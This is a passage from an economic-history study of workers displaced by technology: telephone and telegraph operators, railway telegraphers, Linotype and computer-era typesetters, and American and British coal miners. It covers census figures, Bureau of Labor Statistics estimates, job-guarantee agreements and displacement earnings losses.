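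The first account also fits most incumbents under 21, except that they left through marriage rather than retirement. Ten years later, 79 per cent of the unmarried women of this age in the linked sample (operators and their matches together) had married, and only 35 per cent of all women in the age group were still working. The switch to dial telephones did not noticeably increase marriage among young operators, which suggests that they were leaving in much the same way as before. Leaving this way may still have harmed them, since some employers refused to keep married women and many people disapproved of wives who worked.

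Operators aged 21 to 25 were more likely to switch occupations, but often moved to worse-paid ones, so they fall somewhere between the second and third accounts. The third account best fits women aged 26 and over, who lost the most jobs and were the least likely to find others. Some may have married as a result. There is weak evidence that a cutover raised the chance of marrying by 3 to 6 percentage points among those who had been single.

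The oldest Swedish workers could often retire in time, but among switchboard operators the older workers were the most exposed. Most operators left by their mid-twenties, and many of those who stayed longer were still decades from retirement. A 19-year-old operator was usually closer to leaving work, either permanently or for a long time, than a 35-year-old.

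## Telegraph operators and the move to the teleprinter

Telegraph operators, unlike local telephone operators, had a new machine to move to. The dial let callers make their own connections, but the teleprinter, a typewriter that sends typed text down a wire to other machines, still needed someone at the keyboard. Employers could teach their Morse operators to use it or replace them with typists.

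### An operator at each end

A Morse operator tapped out each letter on a key as a pattern of short and long signals. At the other end, a second operator listened to the receiver's clicks and wrote down the words. Both needed special training, and the slowest listener on a circuit set the speed for everyone. A news agency that sent its reports to 20 newspapers on one circuit needed one operator to send and 20 to receive.

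Pressing a key on a teleprinter sent a coded set of electrical pulses, and every machine on the circuit typed the letter unattended. At a newspaper, the only work left at the receiving end was for an office boy to tear off the paper and take it to the editors. Teleprinters usually ran at 60 words a minute, compared with about 35 for Morse. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1932), an ordinary typist could learn the machine in a few days.

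The Bureau of Labor's *Investigation of Western Union and Postal Telegraph-Cable Companies* (1909) describes three kinds of employer that hired Morse operators. Telegraph companies employed them in their own offices. Railways employed them at stations, where they also handled telegrams for the public. News agencies, stockbrokers and large firms rented wires and hired their own operators. The investigators also asked operators about their use of typewriters and what they spent on them, so some could evidently type already. Learning the keyboard was probably not what kept most operators from the teleprinter.

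### Fifty years of decline

The US Census Bureau counted telegraph operators every ten years. The figures cover everyone in the labour force, including people looking for work.

| Year | Telegraph operators | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 56,000 | |
| 1910 | 66,000 | +18% |
| 1920 | 75,000 | +14% |
| 1930 | 68,000 | −9% |
| 1940 | 42,000 | −38% |
| 1950 | 36,000 | −14% |
| 1960 | 21,000 | −40% |
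| 1970 | 13,000 | −38% |

The change for the 1950s is based on a 1950 figure of 35,000, which fits the 1960 census definitions. The counts don't separate Morse operators from any teleprinter operators among them, and probably leave out many railway telegraphers whose main job was running a station.

If operators worked from 20 to 65 and their ages were evenly spread, about 22 per cent of them would reach retirement in any decade. Their number fell by only 9 per cent in the 1920s, so the occupation must still have been taking on recruits. In the 1930s, retirement would have removed about 15,000 of the 68,000 operators, but the number fell by 26,000, so at least 11,000 more must have died, changed occupation or left the labour force. An older workforce would have had more retirements and fewer of these other departures.

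The occupation lost 83 per cent of its members between 1920 and 1970. Anyone who was 20 in 1920 was 70 by 1970, so nearly all of the 13,000 operators who remained had joined after the decline began. Retirement could explain why most of the 1920 operators left, provided they could keep their jobs until retirement age, but in parts of the trade the work disappeared much too quickly for that.

### The news agencies

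The main American news agencies began using teleprinters in 1915 and changed over quickly after 1922. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted the agencies' operators and their connections to newspapers.

| | 1915 | 1922 | 1929 | 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse connections | 854 | 1,181 | 408 | 398 |
| Teleprinter connections | 79 | 416 | 2,037 | 2,317 |
| Morse operators | 1,114 | 1,549 | 625 | 586 |
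| Teleprinter operators | 11 | 67 | 229 | 335 |

The number of Morse operators fell by 60 per cent between 1922 and 1929, or about 12 per cent a year, which is too fast for retirement to explain. Between 1922 and 1931 the agencies increased their connections by 70 per cent while cutting their Morse and teleprinter operators by a combined 43 per cent.

The Bureau also estimated how many jobs for operators the teleprinter had eliminated. The 335 teleprinter operators included part-timers and did the work of 243 full-time staff. The receiving machines, adjusted in the same way for hours of use, came to 1,937. Under Morse, each receiving machine would have needed an operator as well, and Morse was slower:

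*243 + 1,937 = 2,180 posts at equal speed*

*2,180 × 60/35 = 3,737 posts at Morse speed*

*3,737 − 243 = 3,494 lost opportunities for employment*

This is more than twice the number of Morse operators the agencies had in 1922, so most of the 3,494 can't be people who lost a job. The figure counts posts that would have existed if the agencies had sent all their 1931 news by Morse, which the Bureau itself wrote they would plainly not have done. Almost half of the connections were on circuits serving newspapers within one state, which now received about twice as many words for roughly the same money. Many of those newspapers would have taken less news at Morse prices, and some of the smallest probably couldn't have afforded a Morse circuit at all.

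The Bureau also made a more modest comparison, which assumed that Morse connections had kept growing as they did from 1915 to 1922 and reached 1,601 in 1931. With as many operators per connection as in 1922, the agencies would have needed about 2,100 operators, 1,500 more than they had. The Bureau thought 1,601 was too low, because teleprinters were already taking some of the growth before 1922. But only 963 Morse posts actually disappeared between 1922 and 1931, so the rest of any larger estimate consists of operators the agencies never hired.

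### Who worked the new machines

While the agencies cut those 963 Morse posts, they added only 268 for teleprinter operators. Even if Morse operators had filled every new post, nearly three-quarters of the lost posts would not have been replaced. The agencies actually kept fewer than 40 Morse operators on as teleprinter operators. The Bureau's studies give similar figures for two other kinds of employer.

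| | Teleprinter operators | Former Morse operators among them |
|---|---|---|
| News agencies, 1931 | 335 | Fewer than 40 |
| Six stockbrokers, 1931 | 174 | 19 |
| Railways, 1916 | 34 | 10 |

The brokers' figure covers only people who stayed with the same firm, so it misses any operator who had learned Morse elsewhere. Another 17 of the brokers' displaced Morse operators stayed on in other work, almost as many as moved to the teleprinter. The railway figure comes from a survey that the railways' own telegraph superintendents conducted when teleprinters were still rare. The other 24 operators in that survey were typists without special training.

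Most Morse operators, then, did not move to the teleprinter, though it is less clear why. Morse operators earned more than teleprinter operators, although the gap was smaller in news agencies than in the telegraph companies' offices. Employers could therefore save money by hiring typists, and Morse operators who could find Morse work elsewhere had good reason to refuse to switch.

Until 1929 Morse operators could find work with brokers, who used them to send orders and reports between cities. The boom in share trading created what the Bureau called an unprecedented demand for them. The news agencies had cut all but 39 of their 963 Morse posts by 1929, so most of the operators who lost those posts were looking for work during the boom. The agencies also filled vacancies with temporary staff while they prepared to change over, dismissed the operators with the least seniority first, and moved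 some to teleprinters. One agency paid for its regular operators to move to cities where it had other posts. These rules protected long-serving operators, whereas among telephone operators the older women had lost the most.

Working for brokers protected Morse operators from the teleprinter only briefly. An operator who left a news agency for a broker in 1925 could have faced competition from the machine again five years later, during a depression. Outside a few big financial centres, brokers had used Morse operators to receive share prices by ear and often to chalk them on a board for customers. The stock ticker, which printed prices on paper tape, took over this work as the New York Stock Exchange extended its service from 121 American cities in 1926 to 369 in 1930. Another exchange had used Morse operators to send prices to distant cities, where ticker operators fed them into local machines.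 It had 27 operators for this work in 1929 but only four in 1930, after it connected every ticker directly. Brokers were also putting teleprinters on their order wires, which they had once thought too specialised for the machine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that brokers and investment firms had 1,163 teleprinters, including spares, at the end of 1930.

By 1931, teleprinters handled nearly 90 per cent of messages at one large telegraph company, and men's share of the operators had dropped to about 40 per cent. Some of this drop may reflect men leaving while women stayed, but the companies had probably also recruited women for the new machines. The news agencies, where very few operators were women, saw no similar drop in men's share when they adopted the teleprinter. The Bureau estimated technological displacement in the principal telegraph offices at about 50 per cent, but this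 figure was based on higher output per operator and is not a count of dismissals.

Elsewhere the separate job of operator disappeared. One car manufacturer had linked four plants by Morse, with two operators at each. It replaced all eight operators with teleprinters, which four typists ran alongside their usual duties. Another manufacturer, whose office was 16 miles from its factory, cut two Morse operators and a typist. By 1932, telegraph companies had more than 10,000 teleprinters in their customers' offices, and firms and institutions had more than 10,000 others on private circuits. Sending messages was becoming part of clerical work, so even a Morse operator willing to take lower pay might have found no operator's job to apply for.

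### Tracing the operators themselves

The Bureau counted posts and machines, but it gave no ages for the operators who left the news agencies and brokers and did not follow them to their next jobs. Fewer than 40 operators transferred. The rest might have spent the 1920s in better-paid Morse work or left telegraphy for whatever jobs they could find.

Linked census records, like those that Feigenbaum and Gross used for telephone operators, could distinguish these outcomes. Men who were telegraph operators in 1920 should be easier to trace in the 1930 and 1940 censuses than women, since men rarely change their surnames. Each man's recorded industry would separate railway operators from those in brokers' offices. Researchers could then see who was still a telegraph operator, who had become a typist, clerk or station agent, and who had no work. The 1940 census would also show their wages.

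Comparing these men with clerks of the same age in the same city would show roughly how much telegraphy's decline hurt them. The spread of the ticker would allow a better test, because the New York service reached Atlanta, Denver and Los Angeles in 1927 and many other places by 1930. If brokers' operators in the cities that got it early left telegraphy more often than those in cities that got it late, the ticker would be the likely cause. The stock market crash complicates this, because a man still working for a broker in April 1930 might have lost his job by the summer, and the next census was ten years away. City directories or union records might fill some of that gap.

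### The railways

Railway telegraphers faced the telephone and automatic signals long before the teleprinter. From 1851, railways used the telegraph to tell distant stations which trains to hold and which to let through. Many later divided their lines into blocks, with an operator at each block station. The operator kept the signal at stop until the operator at the next station telegraphed that the last train had passed. The number of telegraphers and dispatchers doubled from 21,452 in 1897 to 43,061 in 1913.

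A device introduced in 1907 let a dispatcher call one station by telephone without disturbing the others. In *Displacement of Morse Telegraphers in Railroad Systems*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) found that between 1911 and 1932 the length of railway on which dispatchers sent train orders by telegraph fell from 175,211 to 97,623 miles, while the length using the telephone rose from 41,717 to 154,462. Stations still needed somebody to answer the telephone, so an incumbent could presumably stay at the same desk and talk instead of using Morse. This was probably the easiest change that any Morse operator made, but it doesn't appear in the railways' statistics, which put telegraphers and "telephoners" in the same groups.

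Automatic signals also eliminated operators' posts at block stations, because passing trains worked the signals through an electrical circuit in the rails. The number of block stations on the railways fell from 12,274 in 1921 to 7,264 in 1932, and more of the remaining ones closed for part of the day. From 1927, centralised traffic control let a dispatcher use a keyboard to set signals and switches many miles away. On one western line it displaced 11 operators along 34 miles of track.

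| | 1923 | 1929 | December 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraphers, telephoners and towermen | 27,564 | 23,187 | 18,185 |
| Station agents who used telegraph or telephone | 19,571 | 18,664 | 17,178 |
| All railway employees | 1,756,981 | 1,686,769 | 1,133,928 |

From 1923 to 1929, the first group shrank by 16 per cent, four times as much as total railway employment. This is good evidence that technology caused the decline, but the fall was only about 2.8 per cent a year, so retirements, deaths and resignations could have covered it. The Bureau attributes the later fall mainly to technology too, arguing that a small station needs an operator however few trains pass. That explanation is less convincing for the years after 1929, when the railways cut a third of all their staff. Station agents, who also sold tickets and handled freight, lost far fewer posts than the specialists.

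### Jobs until retirement or death

In 1927 the British government chose to make a similar change only as fast as people left. The Post Office wanted more women to operate its keyboard telegraphs, work it considered especially suitable for them. The Postmaster-General told Parliament that no established officers would be dismissed (Hansard, 1927). He couldn't estimate the saving over any period because it depended on when vacancies occurred. The promise covered only established civil servants, and the government could presumably have changed its mind.

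An attrition agreement makes such a policy contractual, so that an employer may cut posts only as their holders retire, die or leave. An early example is the Southern Pacific, a large American railway, which still had telegraphers in small-town stations in the early 1960s, although automatic relay systems had taken over most of their function. Time's *Railroads* reports that the company virtually guaranteed to keep all of them until retirement or death to avoid a strike.

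The agreement in effect required the occupation to shrink through cohort replacement, with older operators retiring and fewer new ones entering. The company bore most of the cost, in wages for work it no longer needed.

The cost of such a promise depends on how quickly people leave. Suppose a railway has 1,000 telegraphers and needs only 600. If 4 per cent of those remaining leave each year, it takes about 13 years to reach 600, and the railway pays for roughly 2,500 surplus years of work. That is more than six years' pay for each of the 400 unwanted posts. If 8 per cent leave each year, it takes about seven years and costs about 1,300 years' pay. Dismissing 400 people with a full year's pay each would cost only 400 years' pay. The promise costs less if the surplus telegraphers can do other useful work, or if many of them are already close to retirement.

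A guarantee may also slow departures. A telegrapher with a safe job and a skill no other employer wants has little reason to resign, so a railway that relies on past resignations to estimate its costs will probably underestimate them. This matters less in an old workforce, where most departures are retirements.

Another railway soon refused its telegraphers a similar settlement. Differences in cost may explain why. A railway with many young telegraphers, or with plans to close a large share of its stations at once, would pay far more for the same guarantee than one whose telegraphers were mostly in their sixties. It would also lose the power to decide when to close each post. The guarantee was worth more to the union under the same conditions, because younger telegraphers at a railway closing stations quickly had the most years of pay to lose.

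Attrition was one of several ways to settle such disputes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Railroad Technology and Manpower in the 1970's* (1972) has a chapter on how railways and unions adjusted to new technology, which also covers advance notice, transfer rights, training, severance pay and allowances for displaced workers. Several of these measures help incumbents move to other jobs, whereas an attrition agreement pays them to stay in their current ones.

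## Typesetters under the Linotype and under computer typesetting

New York's newspaper typesetters won job guarantees in 1974, much like those the Southern Pacific gave its telegraphers. Typesetters had no such guarantees in the 1890s, when the Linotype machine replaced hand typesetting, but thousands of printers learned to run it and the trade kept growing. Computers replaced the Linotype in the 1970s, an equally drastic change. Its operators took a training course, but there was soon too little work for them. The International Typographical Union (ITU) represented the printers both times, so comparing the two changes may show when retraining keeps incumbents in an occupation.

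### From loose type to the journalist's keyboard

A hand compositor picked metal letters from a case one at a time, lined them up, spaced each line to fit the column, and put every letter back after printing. Early typesetting machines could triple the output of a fast compositor. According to History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded*, the machines were profitable only if low-paid boys or women sorted the used letters. The London compositors' union never allowed this, so London printers rarely used them.

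The Linotype, which a New York newspaper first used in 1886, removed the need for sorting. The operator typed a line on a keyboard, and the machine assembled a mould for each letter and cast the line as one strip of metal. It then returned the moulds to their places, and printers melted down the strips after use.

Photocomposition, or "cold type", produces an image of the text on photographic paper or film instead of casting it in metal. Printers cut out the columns and paste them onto a page. Typesetters still have keyboard work if they retype the journalists' stories. Direct entry eliminates that work because the computer sets the type from what the journalists themselves typed. Pagination software then arranges the columns on the page, which eliminates the pasting as well.

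### How printers got the Linotype jobs

The International Typographical Union (ITU) decided early to accept the Linotype. In 1888, when the United States and Canada had fewer than 100 typesetting machines, its convention urged local unions to have their members run the machines for the same pay as hand compositors. From 1889, a binding rule let only trained printers run them in union offices. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, reports that printers were reluctant at first and that the next convention had to urge them to learn.

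Local unions then arranged the training. Beginners produced little in the first few weeks, so the unions agreed to lower pay for a limited learning period. Several of the larger locals bought or rented machines for members to practise on. Most locals also persuaded employers to keep their existing staff as operators instead of bringing in experienced operators from other cities, who would have displaced local printers and left vacancies elsewhere for new apprentices to fill.

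The union also restricted apprentices, who had always been free to do any work in a printing office. For most of the 1890s they could use the Linotype only in the last weeks of their training, if at all. Members feared that apprentices would learn it much faster than displaced hand compositors, most of whom had to learn the machine or leave the trade. The union relaxed the rule in 1893 but largely reversed the change a year later, when displacement was getting worse. It was trying to reserve the new work for incumbents, whereas in most of the declines described so far, young people went into the new work while incumbents stayed in the old.

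By January 1904, the areas covered by 625 local unions had 10,604 machine operators, and about 94 per cent of the male operators were union members. Some operators had entered printing after the Linotype arrived, so fewer than 10,604 were hand compositors who had retrained. Barnett does not say how many had retrained.

### What the machine did to employment

Compositors measured their work in ems, an em being a square as wide as the type is high. A hand compositor set no more than about 1,000 ems an hour on average, and a Linotype operator 4,000 to 6,000. Barnett estimated how many hand compositors it would have taken to do the machines' work in 1904:

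*7,500 machines × 4 hand compositors = 30,000*

*30,000 × 1.5 operators per machine, because of shift work = 45,000*

*45,000 × 0.8, because operators worked eight hours instead of ten = 36,000*

The machines needed about 11,250 operators, so the net saving was about 25,000 workers. Much of that saving was on work that nobody would have ordered at the old price, as in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate for the news agencies.

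An 1895 count by the secretary of the New York union is a better guide to the early losses. In 15 offices with 293 Linotypes, the number of printers had fallen by 36 per cent, from 1,512 to 968. The offices lost fewer than two jobs per machine, partly because 300 to 400 printers had become operators. The secretary also counted 396 substitutes who filled in for absent printers before the machines arrived, but gave no later figure for them, so the total loss of work may have been larger.

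The worst years were 1894 to 1896, when manufacturers built 2,723 Linotypes during a depression. Printers who had lost their jobs looked for work as substitutes in the remaining hand offices. In several cities the union limited everyone to five days a week to give substitutes more shifts.

Most of those who remained unemployed were older men who couldn't work the machine fast enough. They had specialised in setting plain text, so they couldn't easily move to other jobs in the composing room, such as laying out advertisements. Some moved to small towns that still set type by hand, and others left printing. A few groups formed partnerships that set type for publishers at lower prices, or started small newspapers. Barnett doesn't say how many of these men there were or give their ages.

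Cheaper typesetting soon created more work. Many newspapers had bought ready-made columns to save money, and most stopped once they had Linotypes. Publishers also competed by making their papers longer, which helped typesetters because longer papers need more type, whereas selling more copies adds work only in the press room. After 1897, growing demand more than made up for the labour the machines saved. Printers and publishers generally believed that the newspapers that had introduced Linotypes around 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before. In the ten largest cities, operators in 1904 earned somewhat more for eight hours' work than hand compositors had earned for ten in 1891.

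The recovery came too late for many of the older men, who were poorly placed to benefit from it. Younger printers moved to the machines from other parts of the trade, but the jobs they left went mostly to new recruits rather than to displaced compositors. An occupation can therefore grow and retrain many of its incumbents while others are permanently displaced.

### Compositors in the census

The trade kept growing for decades. According to Barnett, there were 15,875 women in printing and typesetting in 1900, about 15 per cent of the total, which implies roughly 106,000 workers. The later Census Bureau figures below cover only compositors and typesetters, including those looking for work.

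| Year | Compositors and typesetters | Change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 140,000 | |
| 1930 | 184,000 | +31% |
| 1940 | 181,000 | −2% |
| 1950 | 182,000 | +1% |
| 1960 | 193,000 | +2% |
| 1970 | 163,000 | −16% |

The definition changed slightly over time, so the percentages for the 1950s and 1960s use a common one. The totals don't give ages, but if ages were evenly spread, as assumed earlier for telegraph operators, retirement alone would have removed about 22 per cent of typesetters in the 1960s. The 16 per cent fall that decade could therefore have happened without any incumbent losing a job. Most of the New York newspapers' typesetters still worked with hot metal at the end of the decade.

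### The 1974 agreement in New York

New York's publishers had known since the late 1940s that they might manage without printers. Time's *Manhattan Project* reports that the New York Times, expecting a strike, hired 350 typists and other extra staff and produced a trial edition that looked almost normal apart from its larger type. The typists used VariType machines, which worked much like typewriters.

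In the 1960s the ITU's New York branch, Typographical Union No. 6, kept computers out through its contracts. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) reports that in 1965 the newspapers gave up their right to introduce new forms of automation in bargaining with the union. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half the savings in wages. The Post gave up the computer, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

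By 1974 the union was in a weaker position. When it went on strike at the Daily News in May, the newspaper could still print two million copies a day, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. An agreement on 29 July allowed the newspapers to automate typesetting. In return, they effectively guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to the same article. Union members approved the 11-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. The Times typeset its last issue by Linotype on 2 July 1978.

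The newspapers also stopped hiring printers, so the agreement protected incumbents but kept out young people who might have joined the trade. *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021) found that unions across New York's manual trades had some success in protecting their members' jobs but less in preserving such jobs for later generations.

Employers sometimes pay to end lifetime job guarantees early. In Detroit, about 90 people still had such guarantees when the newspapers and the local typographical union agreed on a new contract after a strike that ended in 1997. The contract offered them a voluntary retirement payment of $70,000, payable over three, five or ten years (CWA, the communications workers' union). For someone ten years from retirement, that is $7,000 for each year of guaranteed work given up, not counting any other benefits. The offer probably appealed most to people already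 planning to retire.

### Retrained printers with too little to do

*Cold Type* (Hochwald, 1988) describes the Times composing room in July 1978, its last month of Linotype work. By then all the operators had taken an eight-week course on the new equipment, but they scornfully called their teachers "typists" and were still much more comfortable with the Linotype.

The course prepared the printers for their new duties, but there were already too many of them for the work that remained, mainly pasting up pages and proofreading. Pagination software threatened the pasting as well, although pasting used skills that printers had learned in six-year apprenticeships. Printers who completed the training and kept their guaranteed jobs could still lose most of the value of their trade.

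Morale suffered despite the guarantee. Hochwald found that some printers liked the cleaner, quieter room and hoped the new technology would turn out as well as the Linotype had. Others worried about what would come next and made uneasy jokes comparing themselves with the machines waiting to be sold as scrap. After hiring stopped, petty squabbles replaced much of the old talk about politics and union business. A print worker quoted by History Matters, a US history website, regretted that computers had split workers into separate rooms and destroyed much of their pride in the craft. These interviews show some of what printers disliked about the change, but not how many felt that way.

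The new computer jobs went to the Newspaper Guild, the union of journalists and newspaper office workers, and to people outside any union, rather than to printers. In the mid-1960s, the Guild had asked for the same veto over automation that the ITU had won. Time reported that it got only a promise that it would keep its claim to jobs connected with new machines. That promise proved valuable when typesetting moved to journalists' keyboards, though it may have seemed a poorer deal than the veto. The printers could trade their veto for job security, but after that they had no similar claim to the new work.

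The two unions planned a merger in the late 1970s that might have given printers a better claim, but the ITU's executive board rejected it in 1981. Even a combined union would have struggled to find typesetting work for printers, since journalists had to type their stories anyway.

### Dismissal at Wapping

British national newspapers show how the same technology could affect printers without a guarantee. In January 1986, Rupert Murdoch's company News International moved The Times, The Sunday Times, The Sun and the News of the World to a new plant at Wapping, in east London, where journalists could type their stories directly into the typesetting system. About 5,500 production and clerical workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them. It had recruited members of the electricians' union to run the plant, and most of the journalists agreed to work there. The strike failed after about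 a year.

Only a minority of the strikers were compositors, so 5,500 is not a count of displaced typesetters. The figure also doesn't show how many strikers later found work elsewhere. But the compositors who struck had neither a guaranteed job nor retraining on full pay.

Technology alone can't explain why only New York's printers got a guarantee, because employers in both cities could publish without their printers. New York's publishers agreed to pay for a settlement. News International, by contrast, had a separate plant and a replacement workforce ready, and British law at the time let an employer dismiss all its strikers without having to defend unfair-dismissal claims.

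*Contractual responses to structural changes in labor markets* (Dertouzos and Quinn, 1985), a study of US daily newspapers, found that workers displaced by new technology were likely to receive some compensation if they had long-term contractual relationships with their employers. Local conditions affected its form, but not whether workers received it. Dertouzos and Quinn conclude that workers have little incentive to resist new technology. The New York case doesn't support that conclusion very well, because the printers got their guarantee after blocking computers for a decade. Wapping suggests that employers don't always pay when they can replace the workforce first, although legal differences make it an imperfect test of a finding about American newspapers.

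### How close the new work was to the old

Linotype operators used almost everything that hand compositors knew about type and spacing, except where each letter lay in the case. Both compositors and typists had to learn the Linotype's keyboard. Its first two columns of keys spelled "etaoin shrdlu" (Library of Congress, 2022), so knowing how to use a typewriter was only a limited advantage.

Employers also had a reason to pay more for skilled operators, because the Linotype was expensive and the operator's speed determined its output. Suppose a Linotype costs $3 a day to own and run. In a day, a printer earns $4 and sets 36,000 ems, while a typist earns $2 and sets 20,000. Including the machine, the printer's work costs about 19 cents per 1,000 ems and the typist's 25 cents. If the machine cost nothing, the typist would be slightly cheaper, at 10 cents against 11.

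Computer typesetting took away this advantage. Typists and journalists already knew the keyboard, and the computer did the spacing. With direct entry, newspapers no longer needed a typesetter, however fast, to retype a story that a journalist had already typed. Printers' knowledge of page design remained useful until pagination software took over that work too.

### How much the union could control

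Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the ITU's strength with saving hand compositors from disaster. Hochwald similarly argues that learning the Linotype required an apprenticeship because of a political settlement between the union and the New York Tribune, not because the machine was difficult. Barnett disagrees, noting that employers in several cities had tried untrained operators and given up, and that non-union offices almost always chose printers, as did offices in other countries.

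Barnett also reports that smaller offices could hire operators whom the large union newspapers had already trained, which weakens the evidence from non-union offices. Printers may therefore have been the better choice partly because the union had given them the first chance to practise. Operators needed several years to reach full speed, and few untrained people got that much practice.

Skill gave employers a reason to hire printers, but the experience of women also suggests that unions influenced who could acquire that skill. Hochwald reports that women in Scotland ran the Monotype, a rival machine with a typewriter-style keyboard, until the men's unions won an agreement in 1910 to stop training women. In the United States, women were about 15 per cent of printers in 1900 but 5 per cent of typesetting machine operators in 1904.

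But union control couldn't make old skills useful on every new machine. Barnett compared printers with glass-bottle blowers, whose union was also strong. From about 1905, the Owens bottle machine ran at a speed that did not depend on its attendants, so manufacturers used unskilled labour. The union didn't try to get blowers hired to run it. The number of hand blowers and operators of older, semi-automatic machines fell from nearly 10,000 in 1907 to about 1,500 in 1924. The ITU faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when it could get its members paid even though newspapers no longer needed them.

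### When higher demand helped

Skill and union control made printers good candidates for Linotype jobs, but there also had to be enough jobs. By Barnett's figures, one operator set as much type in eight hours as 3.2 hand compositors did in ten. If newspapers had set no more type than before, they would have needed fewer than a third of the compositors the machines replaced as operators, even if every one of those compositors had retrained well.

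In Melbourne, the Linotype arrived during the depression of the 1890s, when newspapers were trying to cut costs. The Age immediately reduced its staff from 120 to 44, according to the city's Old Treasury Building museum. That was a cut of 63 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in New York, although the printers' old skills were presumably just as useful on the machine. Differences in the unions or in the number of machines might explain part of the gap, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of demand.

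More demand for print wouldn't have helped typesetters in the same way after the 1970s. If journalists type directly into the system, a newspaper that doubles its pages needs more journalists but no more people to retype their stories. *As the Ink Fades* (Neuschatz, 2017) describes how typesetting eventually spread well beyond newspapers and printing firms. By the end of the century, office workers at their desks were producing the kinds of documents they had once sent to a typesetter.

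## Coal miners after mechanisation and pit closure

Many coal miners lived where the mine was the main employer, so those who lost their jobs might have to move to find any work, whereas a typesetter in New York could look for other work in the same city. Mechanisation removed some of the jobs at a mine that stayed open, and the company could often cut its workforce through ordinary turnover. A closure removed every job at once, including those of the youngest and most skilled miners.

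### Loading machines in American mines

American mines mechanised one task at a time. Machines cut the slot beneath the seam for 25 per cent of the country's soft coal in 1900 and about 75 per cent by 1929 (Jerome 1934, *Changes in Mechanization*). In 1929 miners still shovelled most coal into cars by hand, but machines loaded 38 million tons, up from 2 million in 1923. A 1928 Illinois wage agreement was the first state contract to cover loading machines.

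The United Mine Workers accepted mechanisation nationally in its 1950 agreement with the mine owners. Its president, John L. Lewis, preferred having fewer miners on good pay to having more on bad pay. The union's pension and health fund received a royalty on every ton of coal, so its income depended on output, not on how many miners produced it.

The Census Bureau counted 10 per cent fewer mine workers of all kinds in 1930 than in 1920, and 5 per cent fewer in 1940 than in 1930. Retirement could easily have accounted for both falls. The number fell by 27 per cent in the 1940s. In coal mining alone, it fell by 63 per cent between 1950 and 1960, from 381,000 to 140,000.

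If miners' ages were evenly spread, about 85,000 of the 381,000 miners in 1950 would have retired at 65 during the decade, but the number of miners fell by 241,000. So even if the mines had taken on no recruits, about 156,000 miners must have died, changed occupation or stopped working before 65, and each recruit would add one to that figure. For retirement alone to explain the decline, 63 per cent of miners would have had to be 55 or older in 1950.

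Mine owners didn't necessarily lay off 156,000 people. Employment fell by just under 10 per cent a year, while about 11 per cent of American workers now leave their occupation in a typical year. With turnover at that level, a complete halt to hiring could have produced the whole decline. But mining towns had few other jobs, and many families left the Appalachian coalfields in the 1950s to look for work in industrial cities. The census totals don't separate miners who lost their jobs from those who left for other work, such as in a car factory, before the company could dismiss them.

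### British miners' earnings after the pits closed

Britain's coal industry had been shrinking gradually, with the help of government subsidies. After a year-long strike ended in 1985, the government began to withdraw its support, and a third of the mines closed within two years. By 1994 only 26 of more than 200 mines were left, and about 90 per cent of the workforce had gone.

Rud, Simmons and colleagues (2023), in *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal*, followed 2,152 miners whose last mining job ended between 1979 and 1995, when they were between 25 and 55 years old. The data come from a survey of employers' payrolls that covers 1 per cent of British employees. Rud and colleagues matched each miner to a manual worker in manufacturing with a similar occupation, age, county, hours and earnings. They then estimated

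*outcome in year k = δₖ × (1 if the person was a displaced miner, otherwise 0) + person effect + year effect + age controls + error*

where year *k* runs from three years before the job ended to fifteen years after. Each δₖ is the gap between miners and their matches in that year, as a share of the person's earlier earnings. The last column of the table adds up the gaps, counting later losses at a discount of 5 per cent a year.

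| | Earnings gap, first year | Earnings gap, year 15 | Total loss, in years of earlier pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners in work | −40% | −20% | 3.9 |
| Miners with earnings again within four years | −80% | −10 to −20% | 4.0 |
| All miners | −90% | −30% | 6.0 |

The last row counts anyone missing from the payroll data as earning nothing. Some of them may have been self-employed, and others may have emigrated or died, so Rud and colleagues treat six years' pay as an upper limit on lost earnings. The figures also leave out redundancy payments, pensions and benefits, so miners' incomes fell by less than their earnings did.

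The sample includes miners who left by choice, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the results. The estimated losses were larger when Rud and colleagues used only departures that coincided with a mine closure in the same county. They were also larger when the comparison group came from metal smelting, another well-paid trade with specialised skills.

Rud and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the total loss to lower wages and one-third to lost employment. The split appears to come from dividing the 3.9 years lost by miners in work by the 6.0 years lost by all miners. This method counts part of the loss as lower wages even for miners who never worked again. Counting their whole loss as lost employment would make the employment share larger.

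It is also unclear how much of the wage loss reflects wasted skills. Before 1984, people who moved into mining gained 5 to 10 per cent in pay, perhaps because the work was dangerous or the union was strong. A miner who became a warehouse worker would lose this premium even if every skill carried over. Losing it could account for a quarter to a half of the 20 per cent gap that remained after fifteen years.

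Older miners lost more than younger ones, and those who left around the time of the strike lost the most. Whether miners found new work in manufacturing or in services made no significant difference to their losses. These losses are far larger than the average loss of 2 to 5 per cent in declining Swedish occupations, but that average includes people who kept their jobs.

### Sickness benefits and early retirement in the coalfields

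Unlike payroll data, census records can show what people without earnings were doing. *Life After Mining* (Fieldhouse and Hollywood, 1999) used linked census records from England and Wales to see what people who were miners in 1981 were doing in 1991. Rud and colleagues report that only about 30 per cent had jobs, compared with an average of around 50 per cent, and that more than half of the former miners said they were permanently sick or had retired early.

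Official unemployment figures missed most of these men, because people count as unemployed only if they are available for work and looking for it. Suppose a district has 1,000 men of working age, of whom 800 have jobs, 80 are unemployed and 120 are neither working nor looking. A pit closes and 200 men lose their jobs. Of these, 50 find other work, 40 move away, 10 register as unemployed and 100 claim sickness benefits or retire early.

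| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In work | 800 | 650 |
| Unemployed | 80 | 90 |
| Neither working nor looking | 120 | 220 |
| Official unemployment rate | 9% | 12% |
| Rate if the extra 100 count as unemployed | 9% | 23% |

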